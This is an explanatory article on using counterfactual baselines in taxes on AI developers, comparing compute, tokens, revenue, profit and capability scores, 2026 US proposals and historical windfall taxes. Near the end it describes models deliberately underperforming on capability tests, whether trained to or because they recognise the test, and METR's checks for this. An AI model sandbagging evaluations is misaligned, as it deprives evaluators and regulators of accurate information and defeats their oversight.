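# Counterfactual baselines for levies and taxes on AI developers

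## What a baseline does in a levy on AI developers

A levy is a compulsory payment to a government, such as a tax. During 2025 and 2026, members of the United States Congress, economists and some heads of AI companies proposed levies on firms that build AI models or run the data centers those models depend on. Their reasons include rising electricity bills, lost jobs and the danger of catastrophe. Most of these levies would apply to the whole of some quantity, such as a firm's revenue or electricity use. A government could instead charge a firm only on the part above a reference level, called the baseline. Economists call a baseline counterfactual when it represents what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

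AI activity is growing fast regardless of what any one government or firm does, so legislators may want to use a baseline to exempt the growth they regard as ordinary and charge only for the rest. But a modest change in the baseline can multiply a firm's bill or reduce it to zero.

### The parts of a levy

Three numbers determine what a firm owes: the taxed quantity, the rate and the baseline. The taxed quantity is whatever the tax authority measures, for instance kilowatt-hours of electricity, dollars of revenue, or tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Tax specialists call it the tax base, as do Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the subject by two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The term invites confusion here, since the base is the thing the government taxes and the baseline is the level at which it begins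 to tax. The rate is the price of one unit, either a fixed sum or a percentage of value. Put together:

charge = rate × max(0, quantity − baseline)

Because the "max" takes the larger of zero and the excess, a firm below its baseline pays nothing and gets no refund. Without the "max", the government would have to pay every firm that fell short, making the levy a tax on some firms and a subsidy to others. With a baseline of zero, the formula gives an ordinary tax on the whole quantity.

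A size threshold can look like a baseline but work differently. Many taxes exempt small firms but charge firms above the threshold on everything. With a threshold of 100 units and a rate of $1 per unit, a firm with 101 units owes $1 if the threshold is a baseline in the formula's sense, and $101 if it only determines which firms are taxed. Faivre and Cen warn that entry thresholds tempt firms to restructure or stay just below the cutoff. That temptation is far greater when the 101st unit costs a firm $101 instead of $1.

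### A worked example

Suppose a developer's taxed quantity multiplies by 2.5 each year, from 100 units to 250 to 625, and the rate is $1 a unit. The table shows the charge in years two and three under four baselines.

| Baseline | Level in year 2 | Charge in year 2 | Level in year 3 | Charge in year 3 | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $250 | 0 | $625 | $875 |
| Fixed at 100 | 100 | $150 | 100 | $525 | $675 |
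| Last year's level | 100 | $150 | 250 | $375 | $525 |
| Trend that doubles yearly from 100 | 200 | $50 | 400 | $225 | $275 |

The developer is the same in every row, but its two-year bill under the trend baseline is less than a third of its bill under an ordinary tax. The fixed baseline and the baseline set at last year's level give the same charge in year two but different charges in year three, because the fixed baseline stays at 100 while the other rises to 250.

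The share of the developer's activity that bears the charge also depends on the baseline. Under the fixed baseline, it rises from 60 percent in year two to 84 percent in year three, and with continued growth the exemption soon covers little of the activity. With last year's level as the baseline, it stays at 60 percent for as long as the developer keeps growing two and a half times a year. Under the trend baseline, it rises from 20 percent to 36 percent, and would reach about 87 percent by year ten because the baseline only doubles each year while activity multiplies by 2.5. A levy with a trend baseline therefore drifts toward an ordinary tax if the trend underestimates growth, and collects nothing if it overestimates growth.

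If the developer stops growing and stays at 625 in year four, an ordinary tax still raises $625 and a levy with the fixed baseline raises $525. The developer owes nothing if the baseline is last year's level, which is now 625, or the trend, which has reached 800, even though it runs as much AI as it did the year before. These two baselines make the levy a tax on growth.

A government that taxes fewer units has to raise the rate to collect the same revenue. If the developer did not react, the government would need a rate of about $1.30 a unit with the fixed baseline, $1.67 with last year's level and $3.18 with the trend to collect $875 over the two years. But the developer would react, and differently to each baseline, because some baselines depend on what it did the year before.

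### Where the charge starts, and what would have happened

Discussions of baselines tend to confuse two questions. The first is where the charge starts, which a legislature can settle by writing a number into law, and that number need not represent anything. The second is what would have happened without the firm or without the tax, which is a question of fact that legislation cannot settle.

In year two of the example, the trend baseline is 200 units and the developer reaches 250, so the levy falls on 50 units. If the developer would have reached 280 without any levy, the tax reduced its activity by 30 units. If rivals would have run 170 of its 250 units for the same customers had the developer never existed, it added 80 units to the world's total. Of these three figures, only the 50 appears on the tax bill. It would measure how far the developer departed from the path it would otherwise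 have taken only if its activity would otherwise have doubled.

For some harms, what matters is how much the firm itself adds. In a comment on *Data Taxation*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about slowing AI progress, a reader argued that a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, but that AI training is different. The first company to train a model of a new generation adds a significant risk to the world by advancing the frontier, the reader wrote, and each company that later trains something similar or weaker adds somewhat less. If that is right, a levy that treats every training run alike overcharges the followers and undercharges the leader. To set the levy more accurately, the government needs some estimate of how far the rest of the industry would have advanced without the leader.

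In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for a 25 percent tax credit on investment in AI security research. According to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), a company would qualify only by spending more on such research than it had the previous year, and would have to publish its findings. Although this is a credit rather than a levy, its baseline has two functions. The previous year's spending is the threshold for eligibility and also a rough estimate of what the company would have spent without the credit. If that estimate is too low, as when a company had already planned to double its research budget, the company gets the credit for spending it would have done anyway. The estimate can also be too high, so that a company that was about to cut its budget but kept it level in the hope of the credit gets nothing.

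### What each purpose requires

The importance of such errors depends on the levy's purpose. Faivre and Cen name three purposes for a tax on AI: correcting harm by putting a price on it, redistributing AI's gains and costs, and funding the public bodies that oversee AI. A single levy may combine these purposes.

A corrective tax makes a firm pay for the harm its activity does to others. The rate should be close to the harm done by one more unit, and Faivre and Cen add that the taxed quantity must be something the firm can still reduce. If every unit does the same harm, as a gallon of water drawn from one strained supply roughly does, there is no obvious case for a baseline. If each unit in the example does $1 of damage, the developer causes $250 of damage in year two and, with the trend baseline, pays for $50 of it, or a fifth. As long as the baseline does not respond to the developer's own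 conduct, one more unit still costs it $1, so it has the same marginal incentive as it would without a baseline.

A corrective levy needs a baseline when the harm lies in the excess itself, for example if AI is dangerous because it progresses faster than society can adapt. The baseline must be an accurate counterfactual. If it is too high, the harm goes untaxed, and if it is too low, the firm pays for progress that would have happened anyway. Accuracy is hardest to achieve in this case. Faivre and Cen describe capability, probability and expected harm as inherently speculative for the catastrophic risks of the most advanced models.

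A levy meant to share gains needs a defensible definition of normal gains. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) sets out the standard account in public finance, which divides profit into a normal return and rent. The normal return is what investors require to invest, given the risk, and rent is any profit above that. A tax on the normal return discourages investment, whereas a tax on rent does not reduce efficiency, because the investment would have gone ahead without the rent. The right baseline is therefore the normal return. Suppose a company invests $10 billion and its investors require a 12 percent annual return. If it makes $3 billion in profit in a year, $1.2 billion is normal return and $1.8 billion is rent, and only the rent should be taxed.

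Korinek and Lockwood point out that high profits under uncertainty may be compensation for risk rather than rent. Suppose only one in four such investments succeeds and the others lose everything. To average a 12 percent return, a successful $10 billion investment has to return nearly $45 billion. A tax authority that looked only at the winner and set the baseline at $11.2 billion would treat more than $33 billion of ordinary compensation as a windfall. A tax that also refunded part of the losers' losses would avoid this mistake, but Korinek and Lockwood consider such symmetric treatment difficult to put into practice. A more immediate obstacle is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, as Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, so a levy on profits above a baseline would for now raise nothing from three of the best-known developers.

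Funding oversight is much less demanding, and the sums are small. For the 2027 fiscal year, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the federal government's center for testing AI models, asked Congress for $73 million for its AI work, according to Faivre and Cen. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee, puts this year's data center spending by the largest cloud companies at roughly $700 billion. A charge of about one hundredth of one percent on that spending would cover the request. The baseline here only has to separate firms large enough to need supervision from the rest, and stay fixed so that the money arrives every year. An accurate counterfactual would be a handicap, because the developer that levels off at 625 units pays nothing under a trend baseline, while its models need as much inspection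 as before.

The purposes also conflict. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an August 2026 commentary for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel observe that a tax that sharply cuts AI use reduces its own revenue, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. They grant that a tax on true windfalls would avoid this conflict, but think such windfalls are hard to capture and the revenue may be years away.

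### The American proposals of 2026

Most of the levies before American legislators at the end of 2026 have no baseline of the kind in the formula. They charge for a quantity from its first unit, though sometimes only for those above a size threshold. They also tend to fall on data center operators, so they would affect a developer that rents its computing power only through the rent it pays.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee from 2027, has the most advanced federal proposal. In August, the committee's staff published a white paper describing an excise (a tax on a particular activity) at a low single-digit percentage of data centers' gross receipts. Wyden released draft bill text on October 23, announced in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). The draft leaves the rate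 open but makes it higher for data centers that the largest cloud companies use, according to a client briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

One exemption in the white paper does work like a fixed baseline. For all but the largest operators, the staff would exempt the share of a data center's assets that predates 2024, reasoning that the current building boom took off at the end of 2023. In their example, a site with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20 percent less tax.

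Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposes a higher rate, a 10 percent excise on data center gross revenue. His October plan also includes a tax on robots and a promise to consider one on tokens, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Сенатор от Аризоны пообещал налог на роботов, дата-центры и ИИ* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts would tax the energy that data centers consume. Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* quotes her as writing that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay", which suggests a charge that rises with size. But Warren has published few specifics, according to NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*.

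Two other measures are based on electricity use. Virginia has enacted an excise on data center power consumption, which TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the first in the nation, while keeping its sales tax exemption for data center equipment. In the House of Representatives, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (Office of Rep. Salinas, 2026) would create a federal tax on data center power consumption.

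Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, floated a token tax in 2025. A token tax usually has no baseline. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he urged governments to tax "relevant companies", or to raise the capital gains tax, to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill for a one-time tax paid in company stock applies only to large AI companies, while H.R. 10044 and a draft by Senator Brian Schatz rely on triggers.

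None of the federal proposals is law. Mayer Brown's lawyers think Congress is unlikely to pass any of them as a separate bill, but that they could be included in larger legislation such as the renewal of highway spending, which needs more than $100 billion in new revenue. Another law firm, Akin, considers the removal of existing tax breaks the more immediate risk to the industry in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), since Republicans too have introduced bills to remove them.

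No known bill or published draft would charge developers for growth above a projected trend. Ramzanali's catalogue, compiled at Vanderbilt University in October 2026, sorts 34 taxes into those on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and the economy at large. The closest on the list is the windfall profits tax, which is measured against a normal level of profit. In its comments on the Wyden plan, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen suggested something close to a year-on-year comparison, but of electricity rates rather than developers' growth. It suggested adjusting an energy excise for data center owners who lower residential electricity rates by at least one percent.

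The idea of a moving reference point has otherwise come up informally. Another comment on *Data Taxation* proposed basing the tax on a "dynamic measure" of the state of the art, so that it would catch models such as any new one with at least 30 percent as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as a leading model. That reference point would move with the best models rather than along a projected path. In June 2026 the essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommended a hard cap on the total computing power a company may devote to research and development, with a progressive tax on amounts below the cap. Both depend on the level of computing power, and the essay called for governments to be able to adjust them as evidence comes in. If a regulator raised the cap and the tax thresholds every year on a schedule based on past growth, the scheme would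 have a trend baseline.

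## Choosing the quantity the baseline is measured in

Unlike an ordinary tax, which needs only this year's measurement, a levy with a baseline also needs the same quantity measured by the same rules for past years or for other firms. A tax authority could start measuring some quantities immediately but would have no usable records of them for past years, and other quantities change meaning when a developer updates its software. The main candidates for AI developers are compute, tokens, revenue, profit and a score for what their models can do.

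### Compute

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, the multiplications and additions that chips perform. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that large cloud companies already record how much compute each customer uses and whether it goes to training models or running them. For past data, a legislature could turn to Epoch AI (2026), a nonprofit research group that keeps databases of AI models, chips and companies and tracks the construction of large data centers using satellite images and permits. These sources could support a baseline for the industry, but a baseline for one firm would need that firm's own logs from years when no tax law specified what it had to count.

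*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules for counting compute under laws that apply to models above a compute threshold. Its main rule is to count all the compute a developer uses to make a model. Counting only the final training run would miss other work that went into the model. Developers often train several versions and keep the best one, or generate training data with another model. They may also train a strong "teacher" model and use its outputs to train a cheaper one, a technique known as distillation.

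The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a narrower count that leaves out discarded branches and repeated computations. Casper and colleagues argue that this would let developers hide substantial parts of a project from regulators. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs below $6 million. They say this figure left out the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, whose costs the company did not publish.

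Suppose a developer's final run takes 100 units of compute, its discarded runs 60, its synthetic data 40 and its teacher model 150. Counting everything gives 350 units, while counting only the final run gives 100. With a baseline of 200, the developer pays for 150 units under the full count and nothing under the narrow one. If the baseline came from years of narrow counting and the tax office then adopted the full count, a developer that had changed nothing would appear to have increased its compute from 100 units to 350. Casper and colleagues want regulators to revise their standards as often as every quarter, and each revision would require recalculating the baseline.

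A levy on a firm's total compute for the year would remove the need to assign each run to a particular model. The tax office would still have to decide which compute counts as the firm's. Casper and colleagues would count work that a developer buys from outside, estimating the compute where the seller does not disclose it, but exempt models and datasets that anyone can download for free. A developer could exploit that exemption by publishing a half-trained model and then finishing it, so they suggest counting whatever the developer itself released in roughly the six months before a project began. Unlike a threshold, a tax would also charge for the same operations twice if the outside seller paid the levy too, unless the government gave one of the firms a credit.

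*Data Taxation* proposes a different measure of inputs, the size of the training dataset multiplied by the number of parameters. When a developer retrains a model, it pays the fee for the finished model minus the fee for the model it started from, so training in many small steps saves nothing. Altering one parameter of a trained model would not make it a new model for tax purposes. One reader objected that a developer could split a large model into parts and combine them afterwards, though it is uncertain whether anyone could train a very capable model that way.

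Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data or testing for national security dangers. Under a levy, this exemption would give developers a financial reason to label ordinary research as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require an auditable justification for each exemption. They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can replace human-written data, which is expensive but takes no compute, with machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot.

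Even a perfect count of compute would be only a loose measure of harm. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that a compute tax would raise costs for drug development, weather forecasting and fraud detection. A high baseline could spare small users who run their own machines, but not those who rent from a cloud company that passes the tax on. A compute baseline would also miss improvements in how well developers use compute. In November 2026 the AI evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

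### Tokens

Tokens are closer than compute to what customers buy. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If its developer later halves the compute needed, the token count stays the same, but a compute tax on the job halves even though the job replaces as much human work as before.

But a token is not a standard unit. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, said, "It's hard to figure out what one token is." Irwin and colleagues worry less about tokenizers, since a tax would encourage developers to use fewer tokens and so less energy. For a baseline, though, the effect is serious. Suppose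 a developer processed 100 billion tokens last year and its customers send 20 percent more text this year. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 20 percent fewer tokens, the count falls to 96 billion, below last year's level, even though the developer is doing more business.

Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* notes that coding, images and video take more tokens than simple text. A developer that moved from text into video could therefore exceed a baseline measured in tokens without serving any more customers.

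Developers keep the token records, and Irwin and colleagues assume they will cheat by overcharging customers while under-reporting tokens to the tax authority. A developer could hide the tokens that a model generates while reasoning before it answers, or secretly serve a cheaper model than the one it bills for. Customers could avoid the tax by running open models on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check token counts against independent logs. If this fails, the authority would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved problems, so for now only inspection, the most intrusive method, would work.

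Collecting a token tax as a percentage of the customer's bill makes the tokenizer matter much less, but it also turns the tax into a tax on revenue. At a 10 percent rate, the tax on a $1 charge would be 10 cents.

### Revenue and profit

Revenue is the best-documented quantity, since companies book it, auditors check it and past years are on file, at least for firms whose only business is AI. A company like Google would have to decide how much of a subscription that bundles AI with email and storage counts as AI revenue, and could shrink the taxed part by giving the AI away as a free feature. Companies can't easily disguise where their customers live, so revenue is more robust than profit when a company operates in many countries. However, Irwin and colleagues note that European countries that taxed digital companies' services faced threats of American tariffs.

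Revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a model used only internally earns none. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models were behind Anthropic's acceleration. A revenue baseline would also have to allow for price changes, since a developer that doubled its prices and lost a third of its customers would earn a third more revenue.

Profit is closest to the gain that a redistributive levy aims to share, and Gordon and Patel expect much of AI's gains to go to owners of capital. Tax authorities already record profit, but it is the easiest of the five quantities to move between countries and between years. Irwin and colleagues describe how multinational technology companies transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, which then book the profits. Governments also affect the figure through tax rules. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive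 Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* points out that corporate tax applies to profit only after deductions and write-offs. Federal law lets data center owners deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment at once. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff suggest ending this tax break.

When a levy applies only to profit above a baseline, the timing of deductions can double it. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a year before equipment costs and spends $6 billion on servers that last five years. If it spreads the cost evenly, its profit is $3.8 billion every year. If it deducts the full cost in the first year, it loses $1 billion that year and makes $5 billion in each of the next four. Total profit is $19 billion either way. With a baseline of $3 billion a year, however, the taxable excess over the five years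 is $4 billion if the cost is spread and $8 billion if it is deducted at once, or $7 billion if the developer can carry its loss forward.

### Capability scores

If the harm comes from how fast AI advances, a measure of what models can do seems the natural choice. The best-known measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon, published by the nonprofits Epoch AI and METR respectively.

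The ECI combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100 percent. In a paper that Google DeepMind funded, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined tests of different difficulty into one scale. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

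score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. With α at 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, a model one unit stronger scores 73 percent, and a model two units stronger scores 88 percent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The models need not all take the same benchmarks, as long as the sets they take overlap enough.

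According to Epoch AI's documentation, its published index now draws on 41 benchmarks and needs at least four results for each model. Epoch scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

A single capability score leaves out some differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the index with four separate scores, including one for scientific knowledge and one for agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with tools. A developer could be above its baseline on one score and below it on another.

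*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced METR's measure, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires software, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took, and finds the duration at which that chance is 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

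Both measures have historical data, METR's for models going back to 2019 and Epoch's going back to 2022. But the figures for individual models are too imprecise to base a tax bill on. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the baseline were four hours, nobody could say whether that model was above it. Part of the uncertainty comes from the human completion times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in those times included. The growth rate changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

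The tests also become less reliable as models improve. In May 2026 METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Changing the tasks can also change the measured record of progress. METR's estimated rate of progress rose substantially after it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones earlier in the year, according to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*.

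The scores may also be a poor guide to AI's effects on the world. METR's tasks are mostly software work with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. METR itself cautions that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate.

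### Above trend on which scale?

The ECI and the time horizon can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. According to Epoch AI's explanation of the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Suppose this relationship holds and the best model gains ten points a year. The table projects each measure in a straight line from its first two years.

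| Year | ECI score | Projected score | Time horizon | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | – | 1 hour | – |
| 2 | 150 | – | 4 hours | – |
| 3 | 160 | 160 | 16 hours | 7 hours |
| 4 | 170 | 170 | 64 hours | 10 hours |

Measured by the ECI, the developer is exactly on trend and owes nothing. Measured by time horizon, the same models are 9 hours above trend in year three and 54 hours above it in year four. The ECI behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon, so each equal step on the ECI multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

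The legislature could project the time horizon as a curve that quadruples every year, and then the developer would be on trend by both measures. Even then, a constant lead would produce a growing excess on the time horizon but not on the ECI. Suppose the developer is half a year ahead, at 165 points in year three and 175 in year four. Its excess on the ECI is 5 points in both years, but its excess on the time horizon grows from 16 hours to 64. A fixed charge per hour would therefore cost the developer four times as much in year four as in year three for the same lead.

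In May 2026, METR's chart put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at around 16 hours, which alarmed many commentators. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off trend on the ECI. He stressed that the ECI covers more than software, so the scale was only part of the difference. The choice of tests matters even when the scales match. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used the logarithm of METR's horizon and found that three of its four measures had sped up while the fourth had not.

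A more radical objection is that no capability measure has a natural unit, so "twice as capable" or "10 percent above trend" has no definite meaning. The ECI's zero point and the size of its unit are arbitrary, as Epoch acknowledges. This alone matters little for a levy charged per point, because the legislature can adjust the rate. But a levy charged on the percentage above a baseline would be meaningless. A score of 168 is 5 percent above a baseline of 160, but if Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same model would be 13 percent above it. A deeper problem is that the distances between models depend on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. Another curve could rank the models in the same order and space them differently.

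Hours measure how long particular people took, though they look like a more natural unit. METR notes that a different way of averaging those people's times would raise the averages by about 25 percent. METR has also tried measuring in dollars, with an "expenditure horizon" that The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The first results use an assumed human wage of $150 an hour, so a fall in wages would lower a model's score.

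One could reply that a tax needs only an agreed unit. Taxable profit also depends on conventions, as the example of the servers shows, and governments tax it every year. A legislature could specify a version of the ECI and a charge per point, and every developer could work out what it owed. This is a good answer for a levy that funds oversight, where any reasonable ranking of developers will do, but a weaker one for a corrective levy, whose rate should match the harm. If harm grows with each hour of the time horizon, a fixed charge per ECI point will fall further behind the harm every year, and legislators cannot determine whether harm grows this way by agreeing on a unit. The unit would also have to stay fixed, but Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again.

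### When a high score costs money

A levy on capability would give developers a reason to want low scores on capability tests, whereas they now want high ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have competed to beat each other's time horizons, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

Developers would have several ways to get low scores. Epoch warns that developers may report only flattering benchmark results, and under a levy they could report only poor ones. It also notes that highly specialized models can score low on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) even if they are very capable in their field, so a developer could sell several specialists instead of one general model. METR does not promise to test every model, and a developer could keep its best one internal. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which METR used to measure the company's progress. But most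 of its benchmarks are private, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the data scientist Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website. A tax office therefore could not simply subtract a public baseline from Anthropic's scores.

A model may also underperform during the test, either because its developer trained it to or because it recognizes the test and holds back. METR checked for this before OpenAI released GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and that OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. If a high score raised OpenAI's tax bill, the checklist answers would come from the taxpayer, and an examiner would need access to the model and its training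 records to check them.

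## Baselines fixed by past years or by a threshold

Governments have more than a century of experience with excess profits taxes, mostly from wars and energy crises. These taxes fall only on profit above a baseline that the law defines as normal. In *Excess Profit Taxes*, Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022) of the International Monetary Fund note that nobody can observe a firm's true normal profit. Legislators have therefore relied on two substitutes, the firm's past profit and a set return on the money invested in it.

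### Two definitions of normal profit

The average earnings method treats a firm's average profit in base years set by law, usually just before a war or crisis, as its normal profit. Suppose a company earned $40 million, $50 million and $60 million in three base years and earns $90 million this year. Its baseline is $50 million and its excess profit is $40 million. An 80 percent tax on the excess, the British rate in 1918, would cost it $32 million.

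Under the invested capital method, the law multiplies the firm's capital by a set rate of return:

excess profit = profit − (set rate × capital)

If the same company has $500 million of capital and the set rate is 8 percent, its baseline is $40 million. Its excess profit is then $50 million and its tax is $40 million.

The methods differ most for a firm that was already very profitable. If the company had also earned $90 million in every base year, it would have no excess profit under the average earnings method but would still have $50 million under the capital method. Hebous and colleagues cite the economist Lent, who in 1951 described the choice of method as a choice between taxing only war gains and taxing high returns in general.

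The capital method also comes closer to taxing only rent. If investors require 8 percent a year, a project financed by shareholders has to earn 8 ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 10.7 percent, before an ordinary corporate tax of 25 percent. If the law first deducts 8 percent of capital from taxable profit, a project that earns exactly 8 percent owes no tax and goes ahead, even if any further profit is taxed at 80 percent.

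A baseline that allows a set rate of return on investment works only if that rate is right, and at high tax rates small errors have large effects. If investors require 8 percent, the set rate is 6 percent and the tax is 80 percent, a project must earn 16 percent before tax to satisfy them. If the set rate is 10 percent instead, a $100 million project adds $10 million a year to the company's baseline. If the company has other excess profits, this saves it $8 million a year in tax, which is all its investors require, so a project that earns nothing would break even. Tax specialists call the resulting overinvestment gold-plating.

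### The wartime taxes

Early in the First World War, 22 countries adopted a form of excess profits tax. Denmark introduced one of the first in 1915, nicknamed the goulash tax after the food exporters who were selling to Germany. Many of the laws used both past profits and a set return on capital as baselines, but they differed on whether the choice between them favored the taxpayer or the government. In Britain, a company's baseline was the larger of two figures: its average profit in any two of the last three years before the war, or 6 to 8 percent of its capital. The American act of 1918 required a company to calculate its tax both ways and pay the larger amount. By the Second World War, Congress had reversed this rule, and companies paid the smaller amount.

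The lawmakers also tried to correct for unusual base years and for growth. Germany took the five years before the war and dropped the best and the worst. The American act raised a company's prewar average by 10 percent of any capital it had added since, so $500 million in added capital would raise the baseline by $50 million.

Hebous and colleagues judge that these taxes generally succeeded, both administratively and in raising money. Britain's tax raised 32 percent of government revenue in 1918, and the American tax raised about 22 percent in 1943. The taxes did not remove all the gains from war. The average return on equity of British companies rose from about 10 percent before the war to 26 percent during it, and was still almost 15 percent after tax.

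The taxes were much less successful at isolating the profit the war had caused. Governments found it extremely difficult to separate the excess profits of munitions makers and certain traders from everyone else's, so most laws ended up applying to business in general. An "AI windfall" tax would have the same problem with a company that uses AI in its advertising, office software and cloud services.

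### Oil in 1980, energy in 2022

The United States Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, in force from 1980 to 1988, taxed domestic producers' revenue above a baseline price, so despite its name it did not depend on profit. Suppose the baseline is $20 a barrel, oil sells for $30 and the tax rate is 50 percent. A producer with costs of $5 a barrel pays $5 in tax out of a $25 profit. For a producer with costs of $28, the same $5 tax turns a $2 profit into a $3 loss, so it would do better to stop pumping. Since the tax did not apply to imported oil, domestic producers could not pass it on to their customers. Hebous and colleagues cite evidence that this poor design reduced supply. A levy on AI developers' revenue above a baseline would have a similar weakness, because two developers with equal revenue can have very different computing costs.

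After Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices, an EU regulation of October 2022 required member states to collect a "solidarity contribution" from fossil fuel companies or adopt an equivalent measure. The regulation defined normal profit as a company's average profit for 2018 to 2021 plus 20 percent. Profit above that level was taxed at a rate of at least 33 percent, in addition to ordinary corporate tax. A company that averaged €100 million in the base years and earned €300 million in 2022 would have a baseline of €120 million and owe a contribution of at least €59.4 million. *Taxing windfall profits in the energy sector* (Palanský and Tuinsma, 2026) examines the results of the policy.

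Palanský and Tuinsma estimate that a 33 percent tax on all energy and fossil fuel companies in 2022 and 2023 would have raised €73.8 billion. Member states reported collecting about €26 billion. Much of the gap probably comes from governments' choices. Of the fifteen countries that adopted the contribution itself, nine taxed only one of the two years, and some may have defined the sector more narrowly than Palanský and Tuinsma did.

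Companies also moved profits. Among 32 energy multinationals with Czech operations, the profit that a group reported in a country, relative to its activity there, fell by 1.6 percentage points when a windfall tax applied. An effect of that size could explain only a small part of a two-thirds shortfall, but it fits the finding of Chiocchetti and Moreau Kastler (2025) that mining and oil groups book part of the windfall in tax havens when commodity prices rise.

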